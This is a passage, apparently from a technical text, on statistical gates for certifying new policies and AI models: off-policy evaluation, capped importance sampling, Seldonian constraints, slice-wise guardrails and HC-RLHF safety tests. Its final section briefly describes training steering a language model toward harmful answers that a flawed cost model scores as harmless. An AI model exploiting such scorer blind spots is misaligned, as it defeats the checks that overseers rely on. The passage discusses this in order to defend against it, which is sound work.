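In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply such a gate to AI agents that do office work under human supervision. In their example, an agent audits medical records by reading a patient's record, answering a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stating its confidence. A clinician reviews the answer if the confidence is below a threshold. The researchers used 375 cases to choose each agent's threshold, then kept it fixed while testing the combined system on another 375. To qualify, a system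 needed a 95% lower bound of at least 76% on its success rate.

Of 16 systems, 15 qualified, one of them only by sending every case to a clinician. The system that failed, built on the model GLM-5.2, had an estimated success rate of 76.2%, which was 0.2 points above the target, but its lower bound was 72.5%. A rule based on the point estimate would have accepted it. Because the gap between the estimate and the bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, certifying a 0.2-point margin would take on the order of 100,000 cases, and sending more cases to clinicians would be an easier way to pass.

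Chatrath and colleagues planned for this by choosing thresholds that reached the target plus 5 points on the first set of cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the resulting systems qualified, compared with 46% without the extra margin. Agents of similar ability needed different amounts of review to pass. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy when working alone, 72.5% and 72.8%, but Sonnet 5 needed review on 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 39.2%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors.

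All of these results assume that clinicians resolve 90% of the reviewed cases correctly, a rate the study did not measure. Most systems would still qualify if the actual rate were somewhat lower. Claude Opus 5 would qualify even at 69%, but GPT-5.6-Luna would need 89%, so it would miss the target if clinicians were only slightly less accurate than assumed.

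## How can a policy be certified before it has ever run?

A team can run a new chatbot on a thousand test questions without showing the answers to a customer. Many other policies have effects that appear only when someone acts on them. A hospital finds out what a new dosing rule does by giving patients the doses, and a website finds out whether visitors click on an advertisement by showing it to them. If the policy is bad, testing it this way causes the harm that the gate is meant to prevent.

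The incumbent's logs can replace some of this testing. They record the situations that arose, the actions the incumbent took and what happened next. The candidate would have taken some of the same actions, perhaps more or less often, so the logged results are evidence about the candidate too. Estimating a policy's performance from another policy's logs is called *off-policy evaluation*.

### Reweighting the logs

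Suppose a website chooses at random between two advertisements, A and B. The incumbent policy shows A to 80% of visitors and B to 20%, and the candidate policy would reverse these shares. In 1,000 logged visits under the incumbent, A got 32 clicks from 800 visits (4%) and B got 12 from 200 (6%), for an overall click rate of 4.4%.

The candidate would show B four times as often as the incumbent did and A a quarter as often, so each logged visit with B should have a weight of 4 and each visit with A a weight of 0.25. The estimated click rate is (32 × 0.25 + 12 × 4)/1,000, or 5.6%. Averaging the click rates of A and B with weights of 20% and 80%, the shares of visits in which the candidate would show them, gives the same result.

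The method is called importance sampling. The weight of an action a is the candidate's probability of choosing it divided by the incumbent's. If r(a) is the expected result of the action, the average weighted result is

Σ p_inc(a) × [p_cand(a)/p_inc(a)] × r(a) = Σ p_cand(a) × r(a).

The incumbent's probabilities cancel, which leaves the candidate's expected result. The probabilities can differ from visitor to visitor, and the team does not need to model how visitors behave.

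Reweighting adds noise because the 200 visits with B provide most of the total. The estimated gain is 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1 points. At α = 5%, the lower confidence bound is about −0.6 points, so the candidate fails a gate that requires improvement. If the true gain were 1.2 points, the candidate would need about 7,500 logged visits to pass 90% of the time.

Dividing the number of visits by the average squared weight, here 3.25, gives an effective sample size of about 308. If the incumbent had shown B to only 2% of visitors, each visit with B would have a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would be 31. A team that expects to evaluate new policies later therefore has a reason to make the incumbent more random. Douglas and Persson (2026) describe a trade-off in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Favoring actions with high rewards reduces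 variance, but the logs may then contain too little data on the actions a later policy would take.

### Long sequences and heavy tails

Many policies make a series of decisions about the same person. The record of such a series is a *trajectory*, and its *return* is the total reward, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its steps. The probabilities of the person's reactions don't affect this weight, because they appear in both the candidate's and the incumbent's probability of the trajectory and cancel.

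Multiplying the weights makes them extremely uneven. The table extends the example to visitors who see several advertisements in a row and adds a milder candidate that shows B 40% of the time.

| Steps | Largest weight (B shown 80%) | Average squared weight (B shown 80%) | Average squared weight (B shown 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 363 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 131,000 | 9.3 |
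| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 17 billion | 87 |

With ten steps and the bolder candidate, about 97% of logged trajectories have a weight of one-sixteenth or less. Nearly all the information is in the other 3%. The candidate would show B at least eight times to about two-thirds of visitors, but more than nine in ten logs of 1,000 trajectories would contain no such trajectory. The estimate is therefore usually much too low and occasionally much too high. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

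The standard distribution-free bounds are almost useless here because they depend on the largest possible value. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) showed this in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* with 100,000 trajectories from a simplified version of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but values above a billion were possible. The quantity being bounded can't be below zero, yet Hoeffding's method gave a lower bound of −5.8 million and the empirical Bernstein method gave about −130,000.

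They solve this by capping each weighted return X at a fixed value c. The capped value, Y = min(X, c), is never larger than X, so the mean of Y is no larger than the mean of X. Any valid lower bound on the mean of Y is therefore also a lower bound on the candidate's true performance. Y also lies between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies to it, with range c.

Capping the weighted returns from above works because returns are non-negative. If a return could be −1, a weight of 1,000 would turn it into −1,000, and the team would have to cap the values from below as well. That would raise the mean, so the lower bound could be too high. Rescaling all returns to between 0 and 1 before weighting them avoids the problem.

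A low cap discards real performance, and a high cap increases the part of the noise allowance that grows with the range. The team must also choose the cap without looking at the data it uses for the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside one-twentieth of the trajectories for this choice. In the Mountain Car example, the best cap was about 100, where the range adds only about 0.009 to the allowance. The bound was 0.154, compared with 0.055 from an older method that depends on the largest observed value.

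They also tested the bound on a simulator trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website, where each visitor saw up to 20 advertisements. The incumbent averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new policy 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. Certifying any improvement at α = 5% took 2 million trajectories, and the lower bound was then only 0.077. With 5 million it was 0.0803. The company's site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could have collected such logs in days or weeks, which a hospital could not do.

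### One candidate, one test

The capped bound evaluates a policy that someone has already proposed. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues added a search for a policy worth testing. The algorithm works in three steps.

1. Put one-fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a single candidate that should perform well and pass the test.
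3. Compute the lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the user's performance floor, and "No Solution Found" if it doesn't.

The algorithm tests only one candidate because testing two on the same data could have an error rate as high as 2α. Choosing a policy and testing it on the same data is also unsafe. In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) reports trying the simplest version, which picks the policy with the highest lower bound on all the logs and then checks that bound against the floor. Its error rates in preliminary experiments were much too high.

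Because only one test is available, the algorithm predicts the test result for each policy it considers during the search. It calculates the mean and variance of the policy's weighted returns in the training set, then enters them into the formula for the lower bound, using the size of the test set as n. If the predicted bound is below the floor, the policy's score is that bound. Otherwise, its score is its estimated performance. The search therefore favors policies predicted to pass and, among those, the ones with the highest estimated performance.

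In the ten-step example, a search for the highest click rate would choose the candidate that shows B 80% of the time. The test would almost certainly reject that candidate because its average squared weight is 131,000. The candidate that shows B 40% of the time offers a third of the gain, but its average squared weight is only 9.3, so a realistic log could be enough to certify it.

When the training set is small, the search tends to find policies that look excellent by chance and then fail. A second version therefore considers only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. In an equal mixture, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time must be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm chooses the proportion by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting a policy on part of the training set and scoring it on the rest.

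Thomas and colleagues tested the method at α = 5% on a four-by-four gridworld (a small maze), Mountain Car and a marketing simulator based on data from a Fortune 20 company. With the capped bound, the method improved the Mountain Car policy using 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. Versions that used a bootstrap bound needed as few as 50, though the bootstrap is only approximately valid. Conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm with guaranteed improvement, would have needed more gridworld data for a single policy change than the entire experiment used.

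No unsafe policy passed in the gridworld or marketing experiments, and the error rate on Mountain Car was below 0.6%. These rates are far below 5%, but the marketing result comes from only ten runs. The floor was also an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate was too low, a policy slightly worse than the initial one could pass without violating the guarantee.

In his thesis, Thomas dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" because it wrongly implied that the algorithm would probably find an improvement. He cautioned that the approach still does not work for many problems, especially those with long trajectories or a new policy very different from the old one.

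### Repeating the procedure

Thomas and colleagues also described a repeated version called Daedalus. It keeps a list of the policies that have passed, runs the one with the highest estimated performance, and adds the new trajectories to the training and test sets. It then searches for another candidate and tests it. When a new policy joins the list, Daedalus empties the test set.

Repetition helps because better policies generate more useful logs. On Mountain Car, collecting 200 trajectories this way with the t or bootstrap bound led to average returns of 0.7 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 when all 200 came from the initial policy.

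These results come from Daedalus2, a variant that never empties the test set. Old test data help determine which policy runs next, and so which data the next search sees. Daedalus2 then reuses the old data to test the next candidate, so the weighted returns may no longer be unbiased. Thomas and colleagues expected this bias to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set, and the low error rates are consistent with that. But those error rates were measured on Daedalus2, so they are not a direct check of the version that the theory covers.

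Even for the original Daedalus, the guarantee applies to each test separately. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy in k rounds was at most 2α. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kα, the figure already in his thesis. After ten rounds at α = 5%, the limit is therefore 50%, not 10%. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − (1 − α)^k, or about 40%. However, the rounds share training data, and Thomas left open whether the smaller limit holds. A team that plans many releases has to account for this in advance.

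### What the logs must contain

The calculation needs the probability with which the incumbent chose each logged action. A website can record these probabilities. A hospital usually can't, because doctors do not choose treatments with stated probabilities, so analysts have to estimate them from patients' records. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) warns that this estimation fails when a doctor's choice depends on something missing from the record. If doctors give a drug mostly to patients who look stronger than their charts suggest, the drug will seem better than it is, and more data will not correct the error. Steier suggests calculating how much the result could change if such hidden influences stayed within a stated limit.

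The incumbent must also have tried the actions that the candidate would take. Suppose the candidate would show A half the time and a new advertisement, C, the other half, and the incumbent has never shown C. Importance sampling then treats C as if it earned nothing. Since a return can't be negative, the estimate is too low on average, and Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound remains valid. The missing data therefore reduces the test's power without causing false releases.

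That protection depends on the estimator. To reduce noise, analysts often use weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. In this example, the estimate would be A's click rate of 4%, however badly C performed. Thomas and colleagues used this method in their 2015 search, where an error can waste the test but can't cause a false release.

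Finally, the future has to resemble the period that the logs cover. Thomas and colleagues say their guarantees are only approximate otherwise, and note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because user behavior changes. The capped bound makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it can't correct for outdated logs.

### Checking coverage first

Steier proposes checking how well the logs cover a candidate before trying to certify it. At each step of the decision process, the analyst estimates weights that measure how much more often the candidate would reach each combination of situation and action than the logs do. The data pass if the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step, the 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30, and the 95th percentile of leverage, a measure of how heavily an estimate depends on single data points, is at most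 0.5. Steier describes these cutoffs as practical defaults, not theoretical limits.

In his worked example, a random policy generated 5,000 episodes in a ten-by-ten gridworld. The trained candidate mostly followed paths that the random policy seldom took, and its effective sample size was only 74. The data also failed the weight check, at 115, and the leverage check, at 0.81. After 200 more episodes chosen to fill the gaps, the effective sample size rose to 312, the weight figure fell to 21 and the leverage figure fell to 0.42, and the data passed.

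The example shows that a large log can be a poor one. Its remedy was to add 200 episodes collected by running the candidate itself with some random exploration. That is fine in a gridworld, but a team can't do it if an untested policy might hurt someone. A safer option, which Steier also mentions, is to move the candidate closer to the incumbent.

The check is also weak because the procedure caps the estimated weights before calculating the percentiles, so a cap of 30 or lower would make the second condition pass automatically. I would treat the gate as a quick way to reject hopeless cases. It does not estimate the candidate's performance, so a team still needs a lower bound on that afterward.

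### Keeping the incumbent where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) produces a candidate that differs from the incumbent only where the logs contain enough data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes the underlying goal as a new policy that, with high probability, performs at most a chosen amount worse than the one that generated the logs.

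SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each situation. Suppose that in some situation the incumbent takes three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the third appears too rarely to meet the required count. The new policy still takes the third action 20% of the time. It gives the other 80% to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value. If no action meets the count, the policy copies the incumbent.

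*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies this rule to children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. The rule is used during learning as well as when choosing an action. The algorithm's estimates of how well a patient would do after an action are based on later decisions following the same rule. Otherwise, the algorithm could favor an action because of a later treatment that clinicians had rarely tried.

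The weakness is that a strict guarantee needs a substantial amount of data for every combination of situation and action, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. SPIBB is a practical alternative in which the user sets the required count for each combination. With a low count, the restriction still makes large mistakes less likely, but a team that wants a stated α should test the finished policy on separate data.

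Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, combine a fallback with such a test. Their algorithm decides whether to treat each person. It finds a set of policies that look nearly optimal on the training data, and where those policies disagree about a person, it abstains and leaves the decision to the incumbent. It then uses test data to calculate a lower bound on the combined policy's gain over the incumbent, and returns the combined policy if the bound is above zero.

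The fallback makes the test more sensitive. Wherever the combined policy agrees with the incumbent, the difference between them is zero and adds no noise, much as pairing removes the noise from questions that two chatbots answer equally well. But a policy that abstains more often has fewer chances to improve on the incumbent, so the algorithm tries several settings. With five settings, it tests each at the 1% level, which keeps the total chance of error at about 5%.

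Sawarni and colleagues used synthetic data with known treatment probabilities to compare their algorithm with two versions of the 2015 method and a simpler rule that tests the policy with the best training result. Their algorithm's error rate was at most 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions. It found improvements more often than the other methods when the data included at least 1,000 people, but the simpler rule did better with 500 or fewer. This may be partly because splitting the error level five ways raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 2.326.

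### Choosing among recommenders

Recommendation teams often have to choose which of a fixed list of policies to try. A common pessimistic approach is to compute a lower bound for each policy and choose the policy with the highest one. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) develops a new bound for this purpose that applies to non-negative values with no upper limit, such as weighted returns. The bound is based on an imaginary gambler who bets that the true mean is above some value. If the mean is not above that value, the gambler is unlikely to make a large profit, so a large profit is evidence that the mean is above it.

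Before releasing the policy with the highest lower bound, the team has to compare that bound with the incumbent's performance, because the best of ten poor policies can still be worse than the incumbent. The bounds also have to hold for all ten policies at once.

Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, studies two-stage recommenders. The first stage picks a short list from a huge catalog, and the second picks an item from that list. Changing the first stage changes what the second can choose, so a first stage that looks good on its own can make the whole system much worse. Chapagain proves that the loss can be as large as the whole range of the reward if the score used to judge the first stage ignores how the second stage picks from the list.

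CASP scores each policy by its estimated value minus λ times its average squared weight, where the team chooses λ. The "doubly robust" value estimate starts with a model's prediction of the reward and uses the weighted logs to correct the model's errors. The average squared weight is a natural penalty because, for rewards between 0 and M, the variance of the plain importance-sampling estimate is at most M²/n times that average.

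The penalty still isn't an allowance for noise at a chosen α. Chapagain's guarantee limits how much value the team gives up compared with the best policy on the list, but it does not directly limit the chance of releasing a policy worse than the incumbent. In simulations and on a partly synthetic version of the MovieLens film ratings, CASP chose policies with better support in the logs, though not always those with the highest value. It seems most useful for choosing which policy to test properly.

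### Replaying the past

In some applications a team can work out what a different action would have done, so it needs no weights. For example, an advertising exchange sets a minimum price for each auction. If the highest bid was $10 and the winner paid $4, raising the minimum to $6 would have brought in $6, and raising it to $12 would have lost the sale. This assumes that advertisers would have bid the same amounts.

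In *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) used this kind of replay to sort 19 pricing policies. A policy is certified if the lower bound on its gain is positive and it passes checks on data coverage and on harm to particular groups. It is dominated if its upper bound is below the lower bound of a policy they keep. All others are unresolved. The procedure left two policies worth testing live.

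The leading policy raised revenue by 47.66% in the replay, with a lower bound of 40.71% after adjusting for the number of policies compared. Shekhar and Howard then froze the policy and replayed it on auctions from a later season, where the gain was 43.87%. The later season is a useful check against overfitting, but it is also a replay with fixed bids. Advertisers facing higher minimum prices might bid less or leave, and the lower bound does not account for that. Shekhar and Howard therefore use replay to choose what to test in a live experiment, not as proof that a policy is safe to launch.

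*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies replay to policies written by a language model. The policies are short, readable programs that calculate how much stock a shop should order. In each period, the system replays a new program on past demand and compares its cost with a reference policy's, which a manager can choose from established rules. It also compares the program with the current champion, the best policy the search has accepted so far. The results are fed back to the model, which writes another program.

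A new program becomes champion only if it passes two tests. The lower bound on its saving against the reference must be at least ξ, an allowance for differences between past and future demand. The lower bound on its saving against the current champion must be at least ξ plus a required improvement. If no policy passes the first test, the shop uses the reference.

The system divides its error level among all the comparisons it might make. With six starting policies and ten new programs, there could be 25 comparisons, five among the starting policies and two for each new program. Under the Hoeffding bound that Huang and colleagues use, allowing for 25 comparisons makes the allowance for noise about 37% larger than it would be for one. The increase is modest because the allowance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

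Dividing the error level is not enough if the model can fit its programs to the data used to test them. The model receives the earlier replay results, so a new program may do well because it was fitted to that demand history. Huang and colleagues assume that the bounds stay valid despite this feedback. The assumption holds if a team tests each program on independent simulation runs, but a shop with a single sales history can't easily do that.

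The final choice is also less strict than the search. At the end of the period, the system considers every valid program that passed the test against the reference, including those that failed to beat the champion, and deploys the one with the highest upper bound on its saving. The new policy therefore has a guarantee relative to the reference, but not relative to the policy the shop used the day before, unless that policy was the reference.

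InvEvolve achieved win rates of 83% against established ordering rules on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data. These win rates show that the search finds useful policies, but they don't measure how often a certified policy turned out worse than its reference, which is the rate the error level limits.

The allowance ξ addresses a problem that the 2015 papers warned about but did not solve. With it, a policy passes only if it would still save money after demand changed by a stated amount. Huang and colleagues suggest estimating ξ from past differences between replay and actual results. If demand changes by more than it did in that record, a policy that passed both tests can still cost the shop more than the reference.

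## How does a gate protect several metrics and user groups at once?

Suppose nine in ten of the chatbot's customers write in English and the rest in Spanish. A candidate's true accuracy is 3 percentage points higher than the incumbent's in English and 10 points lower in Spanish. Its true overall gain is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10, or 1.7 points. A gate that tests only overall accuracy should release this candidate, even though it is much worse for Spanish-speaking customers. Collecting more data makes the release more likely, because the average really has improved.

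Real updates are often mixed in this way. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how often language models met individual requirements, such as mentioning customer support, before and after updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families. Most results were stable or better, but 22.9% got worse. The update from the May to the August version of GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely on average to write answers that are easy to skim. Identifying which answers an update has made worse is also hard. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model, and found that the best one differed between tasks and updates.

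A team can instead separately test each group it cares about, called a *slice*. A *guardrail metric* is a measurement, such as the share of users whose app crashes, that must not get worse by more than a tolerance. The same statistics apply to both. Each slice or guardrail has its own true gain and tolerance, and the gate has to produce one decision from all of them.

### Stating what must not happen

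Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a general way to build such requirements into machine learning. They call it the Seldonian framework, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user describes each kind of undesirable behavior with a function g, scaled so that zero or less is acceptable, and gives it an error level. The algorithm must then satisfy

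Pr(gᵢ ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − αᵢ

for every constraint i, where gᵢ is the true value for whatever solution the algorithm returns. To limit the chatbot's loss in Spanish, a team would set g to −D − ε, with D measured on Spanish questions. An upper bound of zero or less on g is then the same as a lower bound of at least −ε on D.

*A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a UMass tutorial by the framework's developers, gives a basic version, which is the 2015 policy search with any number of constraints in place of a single performance floor. The algorithm uses one part of the data to pick a candidate and the other part to compute an upper bound on each constraint function g. It returns the candidate only if all the bounds are zero or less. When performance and safety conflict, the search tends to predict too readily that a candidate will pass this test. To correct for this, the tutorial doubles the allowance for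 noise when predicting the test result, which it calls a hack. The real test keeps the ordinary allowance, so the doubling affects how often the algorithm finds a solution but not its error level.

Thomas and colleagues first applied the framework to predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. They then tried five definitions of fairness in a second task, predicting whether a student's average would exceed 3.0. Two existing algorithms designed for fairness each violated at least one definition, while the Seldonian ones reliably met all five.

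The third application was a simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes, in which a policy calculates how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. A standard learning algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found better policies from one to five months of data. A penalty only lowers a harmful policy's score, so with noisy data that policy can still score highest. A constraint with a test keeps the old policy until there is enough evidence that a new one meets the constraint.

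Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not protect against harms the user did not think to describe. For example, a constraint on low blood sugar would not stop a policy that caused a different side effect.

### Why the slices can share one error level

If a gate runs 32 tests at α = 5%, the team doesn't have to divide α by 32 to avoid false releases, provided that the candidate must pass every test. Zhang and colleagues give a short proof, based on a standard result about intersection–union tests.

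A release is false if the candidate exceeds the tolerance on at least one slice. If a candidate frozen before the test exceeds it on Spanish, for example, a valid Spanish test passes that candidate with probability at most α. The gate also requires the candidate to pass the other 31 tests, which can't make its release more likely. The probability of a false release is therefore at most α, however many slices there are.

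The proof does not assume that the slices are independent. The worst case is a candidate that harms just one slice and does very well on the others, because then only one test is likely to reject it. A candidate exactly at the limit on two independent slices would pass both tests only 0.25% of the time.

The argument also strengthens the Seldonian guarantee, which limits the chance of violating each constraint separately. When a single frozen solution must pass every test on fresh data, the chance of returning one that violates any constraint is at most the largest of the αᵢ, not their sum.

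With 32 independent slices and a 95% lower bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is too high is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. A team may still use these bounds for a joint release decision at α = 5%, but it needs a stricter level for each bound if it wants to publish the claim that all 32 are correct together.

### When any one success is enough

A team needs to divide α among its metrics when a significant improvement in any one of them would count as success. Suppose there are five independent metrics and the candidate affects none of them. If the team tests each at 5%, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Testing each at 1% limits that chance to at most 5%.

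Under Spotify's rule for online experiments, a change should ship only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric stays within its tolerance (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*). With S success metrics, the company tests each at significance level α/S and each guardrail at the full α. In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more music without listening to fewer podcasts, so music minutes are the success metric and podcast minutes are the guardrail.

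The rule also requires that no metric show a statistically significant deterioration and that the experiment pass quality checks, such as whether the two groups of users are as large as planned. The deterioration check catches metrics that have clearly worsened but by less than the tolerance, which non-inferiority tests miss. This no-detected-harm rule would be unsafe alone, but as an extra condition it can only reduce the number of releases.

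However, some metrics get only the deterioration check, such as the share of users who experience a crash in the Spotify example. A change that increased crashes could ship if the experiment was too small to detect the increase. A team that considers crashes serious should make them a guardrail, with a tolerance and a lower-bound test.

### The cost in power

Every added slice or guardrail gives a good candidate another chance to fail. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if ten independent guardrails each have the usual 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

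A gate can limit the overall chance of a missed release to β by dividing β among its tests. For 80% power overall with ten guardrails and one success metric, each test gets a β of 0.2/11, or about 98% power. By the sample-size formula for the normal bound, that takes about 2.3 times as many users as 80% power does.

Protecting slices takes many more examples, because each slice needs its own. Suppose the company wants to certify that accuracy falls by no more than 2 points in any of 32 languages. The candidate is truly as good as the incumbent in all of them, and the two models disagree on 10% of questions. A single language would need about 2,100 questions for 90% power. To have at least a 90% chance of passing in all 32, the company needs about 4,800 questions per language, slightly more than twice as many. The total is about 153,000, which is 72 times the size of the single-language test.

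Zhang and colleagues measured both effects in simulations with 512 examples per slice, a tolerance of 0.02 and α = 5%. The harmful candidate lost 0.022 on one slice, 0.002 beyond the tolerance, and gained 0.08 on all the others. The good candidate gained 0.01 on every slice. Each result in the table comes from 20,000 trials.

| Candidate and release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
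| Harmful, no detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful, exact test at α | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Harmful, exact test at α divided by slices | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Good, exact test at α | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |
| Good, exact test at α divided by slices | 96.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse as the number of slices grows. To avoid false alarms across 32 slices, it divides α by 32. This makes the rule more permissive, because each alarm requires stronger evidence and the one harmed slice is even less likely to trigger one. The exact lower-bound test keeps its error rate below 5% without any correction. Dividing α in that test would protect against an error that can't occur in the joint decision, and with 32 slices it would block the good candidate in every trial.

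Even without the division, the good candidate passes all 32 tests less than a quarter of the time. With 2,048 examples per slice it passes essentially always, but that requires more than 65,000 examples in total. Correlation between slices can also help. When the simulated results rose and fell together across all 32 slices, the good candidate passed 95.7% of the time with 512 examples per slice, and the harmful one still passed less than 3% of the time. A company might get part of this benefit by using translations of the same questions in every language.

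### Too few examples to release anything

The same researchers used small neural networks in their handwritten-digits experiment and treated each of the ten digits as a slice. The public dataset has only 1,797 images, and after they set aside data for training and other purposes, 35 to 37 of each digit remained for the release test. The tolerance was 3 percentage points.

In the first experiment, they continued training the incumbent on only the digits 0 to 4. The new network forgot the other digits, so overall accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then mixed the old and new networks' weights, and the best mixtures had slightly higher average accuracy than the incumbent. In a second experiment, they continued training on all ten digits, and the resulting network reached 95.9% accuracy. The gate rejected every proposed mixture in all five runs of each experiment.

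No candidate could have passed. With 36 images, Hoeffding's bound subtracts about 41 points from the measured gain, so a candidate would have to score 38 points higher than the incumbent on each digit. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is impossible when the incumbent is already more than 90% accurate. Reducing the subtracted amount to 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit.

A tighter bound would help, but not enough. Suppose that on 3% of the images of some digit, the candidate is wrong and the incumbent is right, and that the reverse never happens. A test of 36 images of that digit would show no difference between the two models a third of the time. To rule out a 3% loss at α = 5%, a team would need at least 99 images of the digit, with no image that the incumbent gets right and the candidate gets wrong. The team can calculate this number before training any model.

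### Testing a language model for harmlessness

Developers of language models often have to balance helpfulness against harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a Seldonian test to this process. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm.

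During training, the method maximizes helpfulness while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold τ. The estimate is the measured average plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The multiple is four times the usual allowance for noise in a training batch plus twice the allowance for the later test. This pushes the model well inside the limit, so it is likely to pass that test.

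The developers then freeze the model, have it answer prompts kept out of training, and score the answers with the cost model. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit, the method returns the new model. Otherwise, it returns no solution, and the developers can go back to the base model. The guarantee is approximate because the bound uses Student's t, and it depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts after release as before.

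Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, at an error level of 10%. None of the returned models exceeded the cost limit on a large separate dataset. That is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials without a failure would be fairly likely even if the true failure rate were several percent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked but gives little evidence about whether the test would stop a bad model.

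They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost but has no allowance for noise and no final test. They used a model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts, and tried five thresholds. Both methods met the three loosest thresholds, but only HC-RLHF met the two strictest. With one run per threshold, this difference could be partly luck. The added caution did not seem to make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4 model preferred HC-RLHF's answer for helpfulness in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's answer in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29.

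### When the cost model is wrong

The HC-RLHF guarantee covers the cost model's average score, not harm itself. One difficulty is interpreting the threshold. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, in which people pick the more harmful of two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons determine the differences between scores but not their level. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, but could make a model that passes at τ = 0 fail. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, but HC-RLHF drops these terms. A developer therefore has to check against human judgments what a score of zero means.

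An average can also hide serious failures, because a very harmless answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another. In the comparison with Safe RLHF, between 1% and 3% of the HC-RLHF models' answers scored as harmful. The same framework could include separate constraints for different kinds of harm, such as privacy violations or help with crime, without dividing α among them.

Even if the developers keep the test prompts out of training, they still use the same cost model to guide training and score the test. If the cost model mistakenly assigns low costs to some style of harmful answer, training can steer the language model toward that style, and its harmful answers to the test prompts will also get low costs. The developers therefore need people to label some of the finished language model's answers.

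The correction for judge errors by Feng and colleagues can use such labels when each answer either is or is not a failure. Suppose the cost model flags 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A true harm rate of 5% would then produce a flag rate of about 4%. Without a correction, a team that required the flag rate to be below 5% could release a model with a true harm rate of up to 6.8%. The error may also differ between slices. If the cost model catches only 30% of harmful answers in Spanish, the same rule would allow a true harm rate of almost 14% there. The all-must-pass rule would not prevent this, because the Spanish test would be invalid.

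Correcting the threshold takes many labels because harmful answers are rare. Suppose people label 100 Spanish answers and find five harmful ones. The cost model flagged three of those five and one of the 95 harmless answers. To certify a harm rate below 5% at α = 5%, the method would require a flag rate below about 1.6%, even with unlimited machine-scored answers. A model with a true harm rate of about 0.9% would have an even chance of passing. With ten times as many labels in the same proportions, the limit on the flag rate would rise to about 3.2%. These figures are rough because Feng and colleagues use a normal approximation that works poorly when failures are rare.

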